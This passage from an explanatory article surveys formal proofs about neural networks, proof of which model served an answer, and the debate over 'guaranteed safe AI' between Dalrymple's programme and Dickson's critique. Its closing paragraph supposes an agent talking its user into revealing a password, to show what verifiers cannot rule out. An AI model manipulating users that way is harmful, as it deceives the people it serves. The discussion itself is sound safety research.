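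Later work extended the method to other small networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied the feedforward layer of transformers that add numbers on a clock face. They found that the layer's units together approximate an integral, much as narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve, which gave a useful bound without running the layer on every input. Wilson Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% in about a third of the time brute force takes.

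A threefold saving on a task with 14,400 inputs is far short of what verifying a language model would require. These tasks also have an exact right answer for every input, so accuracy is easy to define. Two of the researchers, Gross and Agrawal, later helped with the proofs for open-source libraries, where the same effort achieves much more.

One practical kind of proof about a large model concerns the model's identity. Anthropic's FlashProve lets a customer verify which model answered a prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve multiplies the computation by 70 to 95. The proof could expose a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. It covers a single answer and doesn't establish that the answer is correct or safe.

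### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether such methods could ever provide strong guarantees about advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues that they could. It sets out the programme that Großmann criticises, which relies on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a proved upper limit on the chance of a given kind of harm.

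Under the proposal, a verifier can check each plan the AI produces, or a simpler controller the AI has designed, so nobody has to understand how a huge network works internally. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, led by Dalrymple.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a detailed reply, argues that proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't supply for the threats people worry about. Even with the rules, a proof would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body and of how bodies differ. Dickson thinks we will at best get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, and doubts that AI will help much with building better models before it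 becomes dangerous.

Since then, proof projects of a size that once took experts years have come to take weeks, much as supporters of the programme hoped. This removes one common reason for dismissing the approach. Teuber and colleagues also proved the aircraft networks safe for level flight, which shows that a guarantee about a learned controller in a physical setting is possible if the setting is simple enough.

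But this progress does little to answer Dickson's main objection. The new proofs are about machine code, which runs on processors that people designed to follow exact, written rules. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for a cell or an economy. The low scores for AI-written models of existing software are also a bad sign, because those models could be compared with the program itself. The scores could improve quickly, as proof-writing did, but better models of software wouldn't solve the problem of measuring the physical world.

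The disagreement therefore depends partly on which harms one wants to exclude. Guaranteeing that an agent can't read a password file, or can't spend more than £500, requires a model of a computer and a correct policy. Dickson's objection is weak in these cases. But to guarantee that the agent won't talk its user into revealing the password, the verifier needs a model of the user. Supporters can reply that an imperfect model is enough if it overestimates what the user might do. However, a model broad enough to cover everything people might do would probably lead the verifier to reject almost any conversation.
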